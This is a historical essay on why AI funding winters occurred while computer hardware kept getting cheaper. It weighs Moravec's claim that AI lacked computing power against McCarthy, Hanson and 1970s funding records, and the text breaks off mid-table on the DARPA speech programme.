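# Why AI winters occurred while computer hardware kept improving exponentially

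## The puzzle and the claim that early AI lacked computing power

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for, and interest in, artificial intelligence research. Histories of the field usually list two, one from 1974 to 1980 and another from about 1987 into the 1990s. The name dates from around 1984, when researchers worried about inflated expectations borrowed it from the nuclear winter that scientists thought might follow an atomic war. The dates are debatable. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the 1970s downturn reached beyond a few elite laboratories. In a sequel, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), he describes the later winter as a slump lasting two decades.

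The puzzle is that computers became faster and cheaper throughout both AI winters. If weak machines had held AI programs back, the difficulty should have eased every year. Instead, funders lost patience twice, the second time while the price of computing was falling faster than ever before.

### How fast the hardware improved

Moore's law is the usual shorthand for this improvement. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. People also use the phrase loosely for the exponential fall in the price of computing.

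The number of components on a chip differs from its speed, and a laboratory with a fixed budget cares about price-performance, the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the machines of 2006, and fitted a separate trend to each decade after the Second World War. The halving times and totals below are calculated from the logarithmic rates he reports.

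| Decade | Yearly fall in the price of computing (logarithmic rate) | Time for the price to halve | Fall over the whole decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 9-fold |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 1,700-fold |

Even the slow decade in the middle would count as spectacular in almost any other industry.

Most of the historical sources give computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By convention, the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation machine, is rated at one MIPS, which Nordhaus estimates to be about 150 million times the speed of a person working by hand. The measure is rough because an instruction on one machine may do more work than an instruction on another.

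Price-performance also differs from compute per program, the computing power that a single AI program could use, and the two can diverge for years. When hardware gets cheaper, a laboratory may buy a faster machine, which helps a program that is too slow. But it may instead pay less for the same machine, or buy several and give more people access, neither of which helps such a program.

### Moravec's estimate

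The compute-starvation account is the claim that early AI fell short mainly because its computers were far too weak. In the middle of the first downturn, Hans Moravec (1976) quantified this shortfall in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* by estimating how far the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, fell short of the human visual system. He was then working with a PDP-10 at Stanford, trying to make a vehicle steer by television camera.

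He measures work in simple operations, such as subtracting the local average brightness, each applied to every point of a million-pixel image. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treats the human eye as delivering million-pixel images, about ten a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation, so he supposes that each image passes through a thousand operations. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second.

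The PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even with tightly hand-written code and nobody else on the machine. A million-pixel image is about sixteen times larger and would take 160 seconds, if it fitted in memory. The shortfall is therefore

10,000 operations per second ÷ (1/160 operation per second) = 1,600,000.

Moravec then allows that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He lowers his estimate about tenfold for this and settles on 100,000 PDP-10s to match human vision.

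He also reached a similar figure by assuming that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change state once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

Both calculations are uncertain. The figure of a thousand operations assumes that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina in layer after layer, and the tenfold discount is a guess. The neuron count assumes that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. But even if Moravec overstated the gap a hundredfold, the PDP-10 was still a thousand times too slow to see as people do.

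Most users had less computing power than their machine's rated speed. Moravec rated a typical AI centre's computer at no more than ten million bits a second. Sharing it among users left each of them about a million. Writing in a convenient high-level language cut that by another factor of ten, and running the program through an interpreter, as AI researchers often did with the language Lisp, could reduce it to 10,000, a thousandth of the machine's rated speed.

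Moravec used an analogy with flight to explain why slow computers held back AI, even if researchers were willing to wait for results. Birds and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, found it extremely hard to achieve. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and builders can then improve the aerodynamics by experimenting with bad aeroplanes. On this view, AI researchers were looking for designs efficient enough to work on weak computers, without knowing whether any existed.

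Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), a more popular essay, illustrates this with his own project, a program that needed several minutes for each camera frame. He often had to process tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped, so a single trial took hours. Some promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100 and taken days or weeks to test, so he did not try them. Slow machines thus limit how many ideas a researcher can test, including ideas that might have made the program faster. This argument is stronger than the comparison with the brain because it does not depend on a count of neurons.

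Moravec noted that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of the field, yet results remained "embarrassingly sparse". His explanation was the size of the gap between the computing power available and the power AI needed. At a tenfold gain every five years, a 100,000-fold shortfall takes twenty-five years to close and a million-fold shortfall takes thirty, so machines could still be far too weak after two decades of exponential growth. He added that colleagues avoided saying so, partly because it might make AI look impractical and lose them their funding.

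Moravec expected a shorter wait. He forecast that the price of computing would fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that, so that by 1986 a million dollars would buy computing power equivalent to a human brain. On Nordhaus's trend, the price fell only about fifteenfold between 1976 and 1986, far short of the thousandfold drop Moravec had forecast.

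### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of the field, wrote a page of objections within about two weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he argues that the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He adds that even a billion times their power, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for, might not be enough to make AI researchers' existing ideas work.

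McCarthy held this view before the essay and long after it. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which gave the field its name, grants that existing computers may be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but says the main obstacle is "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them. When a program needed vast amounts of calculation to match a person, as chess programs did, he took this as proof that its designers did not understand how to do the task efficiently. A critic might object that this argument makes his position very hard to refute, since no success achieved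 with faster hardware could count against it.

McCarthy's most telling objection to Moravec is that a slow computer can still finish if someone lets it run. By Moravec's figures, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would process one image completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. The newer KL-10 model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. McCarthy reasoned that if Moravec had a brute-force method for vision, he could already demonstrate it on one picture. Moravec had written that such methods were known for most AI problems, which McCarthy called "simply false".

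The objection seriously weakens the flight analogy. An underpowered aeroplane cannot fly, but an underpowered computer can still run a program slowly, so the absence of any slow demonstration suggests that researchers lacked a method as well as computing power. The objection is not decisive, because finding a program may take thousands of runs, far more than running the finished program once, and Moravec's complaint about trials lasting for weeks still applies to that search. Waiting longer also doesn't solve a shortage of memory. A PDP-10 with full memory held about 9.4 million bits, and a single million-pixel image at eight bits a pixel would have filled most of it.

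The two men were also closer than their opening positions suggest. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the millionfold increase in power that Moravec wanted, but he denied that the increase was sufficient or strictly necessary. Even if he was right on both points, weak computers could still have delayed the field by decades.

When DARPA, the US defence research agency, returned to AI on a large scale in 1983, it assumed that existing approaches to language, vision and expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists) would be ready for wide use once the hardware improved, according to Communications of the ACM. DARPA in effect sided with Moravec on the point McCarthy had doubted most.

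### Three versions of the account

People who blame a lack of computing power may mean any of three things, each tested below. These explanations differ most in what they predict about timing. Why the programs fell short is a separate question from why the money stopped when it did.

**Downturns follow slowdowns in hardware.** In this version, AI prospers while computers improve quickly and suffers when improvement slows. It is the only version that predicts the dates of the winters from hardware alone, which also makes it the easiest to refute. Nordhaus's slowest postwar decade, from 1975, overlaps most of the first downturn, but this is weak support. That downturn conventionally starts in 1974, and Nordhaus, who set the break points between his trends at ten-year intervals, could not settle when the slowdown began or what caused it. The second downturn fits far worse, because it began about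 two years into the fastest decade in the table. A defender of this version would have to argue from compute per program instead of price-performance. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, says compute per program stayed at about one MIPS until around 1990.

The plainest reading of the 1976 essay is that hardware was too weak throughout. This may explain why the programs disappointed, but it does not explain why funding stopped in 1974 and not in 1968, because computing power was short in both years and in the boom years too. Anyone who holds this view needs a separate explanation for the dates, perhaps what researchers had promised or how long funders were prepared to wait. The view also predicts that the best modern programs should do badly on old computers. If they do well, McCarthy was right about what was missing.

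**Progress comes quickly once computing power passes a threshold.** In a threshold model, a capability is nearly useless below some level of compute and improves steeply above it. The flight analogy is a claim of this sort, since an aeroplane with half the power it needs stays on the ground. This version addresses the puzzle most directly, because a computer that goes from a hundred-thousandth of the necessary power to a ten-thousandth has improved tenfold and still cannot do the job. Like a constant shortage, a threshold does not predict when funders will give up, but it does predict when the winter should end and that the end should be abrupt.

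However, anyone can fit a threshold to any history by choosing its level afterwards. Moravec's figure for human-level performance rose from about a trillion operations a second in the early 1970s to ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion in the 1990s, while the expected date moved from about ten years away to about 2030. He had reasons for each revision, and the later estimates drew on better knowledge of the retina. But a threshold can explain the winters only if someone can establish its level without relying on when AI began to work.

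## Records of the computers that AI programs ran on

Falling prices do not match the dates of the winters, so any explanation that blames slow hardware depends on which machines AI researchers actually used. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS" between 1960 and 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold. If he was right, AI researchers hardly benefited from thirty years of exponential progress in hardware.

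The hundred-thousandfold figure follows from the growth rates he gives. Computing power at a given price doubled every two years until 1980, then every eighteen months in the 1980s. Ten doublings followed by nearly seven give an increase of about 100,000-fold. Nordhaus's rates imply a smaller increase, about 14,000-fold from 1965 to 1990, but the contrast with a flat line would remain even if the two estimates differed by much more.

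### One MIPS at falling prices

The table below combines Moravec's speeds with prices from the same article and from *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a preview of his book *Robot*.

| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | $10 million or more | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
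| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | Personal computers and workstations | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | Personal computers and workstations | a few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

Moravec links each step to funding. In the 1950s, the handful of AI centres had the largest computers available. The first reasoning and translation programs disappointed, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American government kept providing moderate funding in case AI suddenly worked. Military-related research shrank with the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories kept using ageing PDP-10s through the 1970s. Funding improved in the early 1980s but was shared among more groups, many of which bought a VAX. By 1990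 a computer of this speed cost $1,000, and Moravec writes that "There was no need to go any lower." From then on, researchers bought faster computers rather than cheaper ones, and speed doubled roughly every year.

Moravec had taken part in this history and was arguing for a position when he reconstructed it. His prices are round numbers, and he does not say which year's dollars he is using. He also gives different dates for when AI lost its access to supercomputers, by about 1960 in the article but after the mid-1960s in the preview.

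Documents from the time support the middle of the series. *Facilities*, a December 1975 equipment list from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists the main processors as a PDP-10 of the early KA-10 model and an even older PDP-6, with a newer KL-10 due in early 1976. The laboratory had 86 terminals. According to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, Moravec's robot vehicle, the Stanford Cart, was controlled by a PDP-10, stopped to compute for about ten minutes per metre travelled, and lost track of its position about every twenty metres.

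Five years later, *Computing Facilities* (Fahlman, 1981) surveyed the options for new AI centres. Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, reported that the vast majority of AI researchers used either a VAX or the PDP-10 and its successor, the Decsystem-20. He expected powerful personal machines, each "at least comparable" in speed to the KA-10, to take over during the 1980s. MIT's Lisp machine, a workstation built to run the main AI programming language, was between a KA-10 and a KL-10 in speed, and the cheaper of its two makers planned to charge about $80,000. The machine AI researchers most looked forward to in 1981 was therefore no faster than the one Stanford had expected in 1976.

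### Why cheaper computing did not mean faster programs

A computer's speed equals its price multiplied by its speed per dollar. If speed per dollar rises ten-thousandfold and speed stays the same, the price must have fallen ten-thousandfold, as it did in the table, from $10 million to $1,000. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) summarizes the pattern: "Prices fell at each transition, but power per machine stayed about the same." Total spending need not have fallen nearly as much, because the number of machines grew enormously.

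Faster computers were on sale throughout. Nuclear weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers while AI researchers made do with old hardware. Moravec also lists a few branches of AI that kept access to the largest machines, including oil exploration, intelligence work and computer chess.

Lack of money was only part of the reason AI researchers used modest machines. Fahlman argued that laboratories should waste machine time to save people's time, because computers were getting cheaper every year while staff were getting more expensive. AI researchers spent most of their working hours editing programs, writing documents and exchanging electronic mail. A modest machine of one's own was better for that work than a share of a fast one, and its owner no longer had to wait until four in the morning to run a large program. Fahlman suggested a budget of $50,000 to $70,000 of equipment per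 researcher, which for a group of twenty comes to at least a million dollars, the price of a mainframe in Moravec's series. A group with that much money could have pooled it to buy a faster machine, but Fahlman mentions sharing a Cray-1 supercomputer only for the occasional job with a lot of arithmetic.

His survey also points to two improvements that Moravec's flat line leaves out. Moravec estimated in 1976 that sharing a PDP-10 left each user with a tenth of its speed, whereas a workstation with the same rating gave one person all of it. The computing power available to a typical program may therefore have risen about tenfold during the 1980s.

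Memory improved as well. Programs on the PDP-10 used 18-bit addresses, which could refer to only 262,144 words of memory. Stanford's equipment list shows twice that amount in total, so the laboratory could hold more programs at once but could not give all of the memory directly to a single one. Fahlman believed that this limit "has seriously impeded the recent progress of AI", and the VAX removed it by using 32-bit addresses. This helped people writing large programs, but a tenfold gain in speed over thirty years is still very small compared with a hundred-thousandfold gain.

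### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any AI researcher. If it depends on the median, he argued, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine had been, which a list of typical machines could not do. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers made of thousands of small processors working at once, before 1990.

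Moravec replied that AI had almost never had anything faster. He said some researchers had learned from McCarthy that they didn't need faster machines, but the main obstacle was money: all the millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought and maintained one serious supercomputer. This seems to conflict with his own series, in which the early centres used machines costing $10 million and several laboratories later had million-dollar PDP-10s.

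Moravec's evidence on the Connection Machine is better, because he had tried to use one. A handful of AI laboratories had received the CM-2 model with 4,096 processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical in 1992 at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer, and tried about half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto it. The processors formed a grid and communicated slowly, so the machine suited calculations where each point needs data only from its neighbours. Moravec's program repeatedly had to line up two grids in new positions, and the delays in moving data kept it to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the ordinary workstation on his desk. He said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use".

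This test covered only one man's program, and he ran it after the stall had ended. But it shows that a laboratory could own an impressive parallel computer and still have little more compute per program than its neighbours. No one answered Hanson's request for the maximum in each year from 1960 to 1990.

On the idea of firing researchers, Moravec first said that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would increase their computing power a hundredfold and put them about seven years ahead, but that the political reaction would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the people would still give each person ten times as much, so Moravec's reasoning seemed to support firing researchers.

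Moravec then put his intuition into a small model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a supported workstation, which starts at 100 MIPS. Full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold more. The price of computing halves each year, and a machine's power is proportional to its price. Since a million is about 2 to the power of 20, a researcher with an ordinary workstation waits about twenty years. One with *k* times as much money for computing waits

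20 − log₂ *k* years.

| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year when the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ordinary workstation | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times as much | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times as much | 17 |
| 10 | 100 times as much | 14 |

Firing 99% of the field and giving its computer budget to the remaining researchers brings the date forward by only six years, because the extra money multiplies their computing power once, while hardware improves exponentially anyway. Moravec redistributes only the computer budget, not the saved salaries. Adding the salaries would at best nearly double the remaining researchers' computing power and gain about one more year. The assumed doubling time matters more. According to Moravec, computing power took two years to double during the 1970s, so a hundredfold concentration of resources then would have brought the date forward by about thirteen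 years.

The model gives only the date when the hardware is sufficient, and Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary research by then. He argued that progress comes from trial and error and some luck, and that getting lucky takes many attempts. Hanson answered that a complete model would need to specify how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

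Moravec's lottery-ticket argument weakens his account of the stall. If the number of people experimenting matters so much, the spread of 1-MIPS computers from a few laboratories to thousands of desks should have produced progress. Compute per program barely changed, but researchers could try far more programs. Defenders of his view have to argue that some ideas need a minimum amount of compute, above 1 MIPS, however many people try them.

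### Programs limited by knowledge

Hanson also doubted that speed was the relevant limit for most of AI. Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing. These researchers had chosen problems where they thought a program was limited by how much it knew. They attributed slow progress to the amount of knowledge that people still had to encode, which faster computers would not reduce.

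Moravec thought these researchers had made a giant mistake. Pioneers such as Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy had tried to copy the conscious surface of thought, he said, whereas most human competence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in collecting all that knowledge would keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as if a few researchers were suddenly given vast computing power. The Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch recalled that the Fifth Generation project, Japan's large AI programme of the 1980s, had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and that little had come of it.

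Moravec's original article gives a more useful answer to Hanson's objection. When common computers reached 10 MIPS in the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, which Moravec's colleagues at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings. Enough computing can therefore replace some knowledge that people would otherwise have to enter, at least where examples are plentiful. Hanson's objection still applies to expert systems, because human specialists had to supply their rules however fast the machine was.

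### Training compute, which seems to have grown throughout

For programs that learn, researchers can estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for 123 milestone systems and finds that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and grew much faster afterward. Thirty years at the earlier rate contain 18 doublings, an increase of about 260,000 times, so training compute does not seem to have stalled.

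That trend is based on only 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. The more exact estimate of the doubling time is 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. Over thirty years, that estimate implies about 120,000-fold growth, and the interval implies a range from 5,000-fold to more than two million-fold. Sevilla and colleagues caution against strong conclusions because they counted only the final training run of each system and chose systems partly for their fame.

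Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the data, has since extended the list. It now includes 38 systems dated from 1960 to 1990, 22 of which have an estimate of training compute. Nearly all are neural networks, pattern recognisers or other learning programs, such as systems for reading characters, recognising speech or balancing a pole. The list excludes expert systems, theorem provers and planning programs because it only covers systems with a learning component. It therefore leaves out much of what Moravec meant by mainstream AI.

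The 22 estimates also rise unevenly. The perceptron of March 1960, an early neural network, used about 720 million FLOP. No later system on the list used more until 1987, and the October 1986 entry for back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, is slightly lower at 670 million. Then NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, reached 28 billion in June 1987, and a network for reading handwritten postcodes reached 1.5 trillion in December 1989. The maximum grew about two-thousandfold in thirty years, all of it after 1986.

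Such a plateau resembles Moravec's stall, but the evidence for it is thin. The list has only one estimate between November 1966 and April 1980, for a Japanese network of 1975, so it provides almost no evidence about the first downturn. The estimates also vary widely. ADALINE, a small adaptive device from June 1960, used 6,600 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth as much as the perceptron of three months earlier. That difference is nearly as large as the growth that the fitted trend gives for thirty years. Epoch AI also treats its most speculative estimates as accurate only to within a factor of 30. A line through these points therefore does not show that AI programs had steadily more computing power from 1960 to 1990.

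Even a well-measured rise in training compute would be compatible with Moravec's claim, because he measured speed and Epoch AI measures a total. Treating one FLOP as one instruction, which is generous to old machines, a 1-MIPS computer would need these times:

- 12 minutes for the perceptron of 1960
- just under 8 hours for NETtalk
- about 17 days for the postcode network.

The entire two-thousandfold rise could have happened on computers of constant speed if researchers had let them run longer. Someone sharing a PDP-10 with dozens of colleagues could hardly occupy it for 17 days, but the owner of a workstation could leave it running. Moravec told Hanson that he had run learning programs on a few dozen machines at a time, for weeks over the holidays. Cheap computers thus helped programs that could learn unattended, even when each machine was no faster than before. They helped robots much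 less, because a robot has to interpret what it sees in time to avoid a collision.

The jump in 1987 fits this explanation, since workstations had recently become common. But the 1986 work on back-propagation had also given researchers a reason to run long training jobs, and the list does not show how much each factor contributed.

### The stall and the dates of the winters

Neither measure supports the idea that downturns follow slowdowns in hardware. Compute per program was about 1 MIPS during the optimism of the 1960s, the downturn that began in 1974, the expert-system boom of the early 1980s and the collapse of the Lisp machine market in 1987. Because it hardly changed for thirty years, it cannot explain why funding changed several times in that period. Accounting for shared machines weakens that idea further, if anything, because the move to personal workstations gave many researchers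 more computing power in the years just before the second downturn.

The stall also ended at the wrong time to explain the second winter. By Moravec's figures, the computing power behind individual AI programs doubled about every year from 1990, yet that winter continued into the 1990s. The largest training runs on Epoch AI's list had already grown about fortyfold in 1987, just as the winter was beginning. Hardware might need several years to produce results that funders notice, but such a delay cannot explain why either winter began, because compute per program had not slowed before either one.

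The stall explains how a shortage of computing power could last through three decades of falling prices. Hardware progress mainly gave AI researchers cheaper machines and more of them, so a program that was too slow in 1970 could still be too slow in 1985. This supports the simpler view that computers were too weak throughout, but other causes would have to explain when the winters occurred.

According to Moravec's own history, declining support for AI in the 1970s led laboratories to keep their old PDP-10s for most of the decade. Funding partly recovered in the early 1980s, and the growing number of research groups spent it on more computers of about the same speed.

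## Documents and membership figures from the 1970s

The speed of AI researchers' computers hardly changed for thirty years, so the dates of the winters need another explanation. Historians can use funders' reports, laws and minutes to work out who withdrew money, when, and on what grounds. These documents are good evidence of dates and stated reasons but weaker evidence of motives, because officials may give a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. They also cannot show whether a faster computer would have made a disappointing program work.

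The first large funding cut came years before the date usually given for the start of the first winter. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, published a damning report on machine translation. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that American funding for machine translation then largely disappeared. By Nordhaus's figures, the price of computing was halving about every two years at the time, so sponsors gave up on translation while hardware was improving quickly.

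### The Lighthill report

Accounts of the first AI winter usually begin in Britain. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outside opinion, so he asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, to survey the field. Lighthill worked on the survey for thirty-nine days, charged £491.40, and finished in July 1972. The council published it with four commentaries in early 1973, in the volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

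Lighthill divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** These programs were meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- **B, the bridge category, or building robots.** These machines imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. Researchers justified them by what they might contribute to the other two categories.
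- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system.** Researchers built models to test theories about the brain and about psychology.

Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and in brain research, though less than people had hoped for. The bridge category disappointed him more, both in its results and in researchers' stated reasons for pursuing it. He highly praised one bridge project, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that conversed about toy blocks, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer". His judgment of the bridge category threatened the whole field because he saw little else connecting automation with brain research. Without that connection, the council could fund engineers and biologists separately and would not need to support a subject called artificial intelligence.

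Lighthill did not expect much from faster computers. He wrote that in theorem proving, the combinatorial explosion (the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program must examine) was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". A funder who believed this had no reason to keep a programme going until better machines arrived.

British researchers wanted more computing power. Edinburgh, the most important British centre, was pressing for a DEC-10 (a later name for the PDP-10), the million-dollar American machine that most researchers in the United States used. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was concerned about costs and gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what it expected him to find. The council therefore probably saw hardware mainly as an expense.

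Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. He also traces its criticisms to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill had once delayed a paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. Haigh goes further and says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Both historians explain the criticism by views about which research and researchers deserved support, and neither explanation depends on the speed of computers.

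The published replies were divided. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and said he therefore had less to add than Stuart Sutherland, who wrote the longest comment. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh also thought that AI was chiefly valuable for explaining human thought, and objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. Michie attacked the report and was still complaining well into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult enough AI experts. Yet Agar points out that Michie had drawn almost the same map of the field for the council in the mid-1960s, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them.

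In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy noted that Lighthill had listed many authors but no specific papers. He also rejected Lighthill's three categories because most AI researchers would not recognise their own work in them.

The usual account is that the British government then ended support for AI in most universities. The introduction to the online edition of the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, however, describes AI research as continuing despite a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major programme came in September 1982 and led to AI's inclusion in the Alvey programme, the government's large computing initiative of the 1980s.

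Michie lost influence at Edinburgh, but other AI work there continued. In November 1982, Lighthill claimed that the changes following his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, but he was defending his own record. A month earlier, Needham and a fellow reviewer had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests the laboratory had been short of both.

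### The restriction on military research

ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. Historians often blame an act of Congress for ending this generous funding. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, approved on 19 November 1969, barred the Defense Department from spending that year's research money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It covered the army, navy and air force as well as ARPA. Haigh dates the act to 1973, four years after this restriction became law.

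Congress loosened the rule eleven months later. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense decide whether one existed. The strict wording therefore applied to only one year's funds, well before 1974. Even if Congress returned to the subject in 1973, ARPA's researchers had by then worked under some version of the rule for more than three years.

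The 1970 act also stated that government support for basic research should increase, with a larger share going through the civilian National Science Foundation.

Senator Mike Mansfield, after whom the restriction is usually named, asked the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, how the Defense Department had applied it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, completed in June 1970, reports that officials reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434, including studies of tooth decay and migrating swans. About half of the disqualified projects had received money from the 1970 budget, totaling $8.8 million, or 2% of the funds available for such research.

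ARPA did not disqualify any of its projects. The auditors thought it had interpreted the law too broadly and questioned a $9.6 million project to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA's director told Congress that the agency had already steered its research towards military needs in late 1967 and early 1968. By this account, the law's main effect was to make ARPA put the military relevance of each project in writing.

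The law therefore did little immediate damage to ARPA's AI research, although it may have done more harm over time. Haigh says that DARPA funding came to require a more direct military justification and to carry more conditions. A manager who must name a military use for every project will find it harder to renew an open-ended grant after disappointing results. But officials told the auditors that the right phrases could make almost any project sound relevant, so a determined manager could probably have protected AI. Neither law mentions computer hardware, and neither accounts for a downturn beginning in 1974.

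### The speech programme of 1971–1976

Lighthill called progress in speech recognition "very disappointing" in 1972. ARPA had by then started a five-year programme, Speech Understanding Research, with far more precise goals than most AI projects. The programme is the best test of whether slow hardware drove funding decisions, because its planners wrote down how much computing power they expected.

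*Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (Science Applications, Inc., 1975) records an account of how ARPA's speech understanding program began, given by Bill Woods, a researcher at the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, believed speech would be an enormous improvement over typing. ARPA asked experts whether they could build a system within three years that understood any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise, using a vocabulary of ten thousand words. After a couple of days they said no, but they thought there was a good chance of reaching a more modest goal in five years.

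Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon chaired the study group, which reported in May 1971. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, its members included Woods and Raj Reddy, whose institutions later took part in the programme. The researchers thus helped to set the standard by which ARPA would judge them. The main targets were:

- connected speech, without pauses between words, from many speakers
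- a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with an artificial grammar and a limited subject
- semantic errors, where the system gets the meaning of a sentence wrong, in fewer than 10% of cases
- a response within "a few times real-time" on a 100-MIPS computer.

Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, converts the last target into about 300 million instructions for each second of speech, which would take a 100-MIPS machine three seconds. The PDP-10, at just under 1 MIPS, would have needed more than five minutes. The planners were clearly counting on much more computing power than AI laboratories had. By Moravec's figures, typical AI computers did not reach 100 MIPS until the mid-1990s.

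Woods explained that the programme aimed at understanding speech and not just transcribing sounds because the sounds alone were too ambiguous. A program also needed information about which words and sentences were likely. In early experiments, people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a recording. They made errors about 25% of the time, even when they could name several possible sounds. When they used a computer to look up words that matched their partial descriptions, and chose the words that made sense together, they identified 96% of the words.

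Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built a series of systems, expecting to throw the early ones away.

| System | First shown | Errors | Instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | June 1972 | 69% of sentences, over a range of tasks | 3–15 million |
| Dragon | April 1974 | 51% of sentences, over a range of tasks | 14–50 million |
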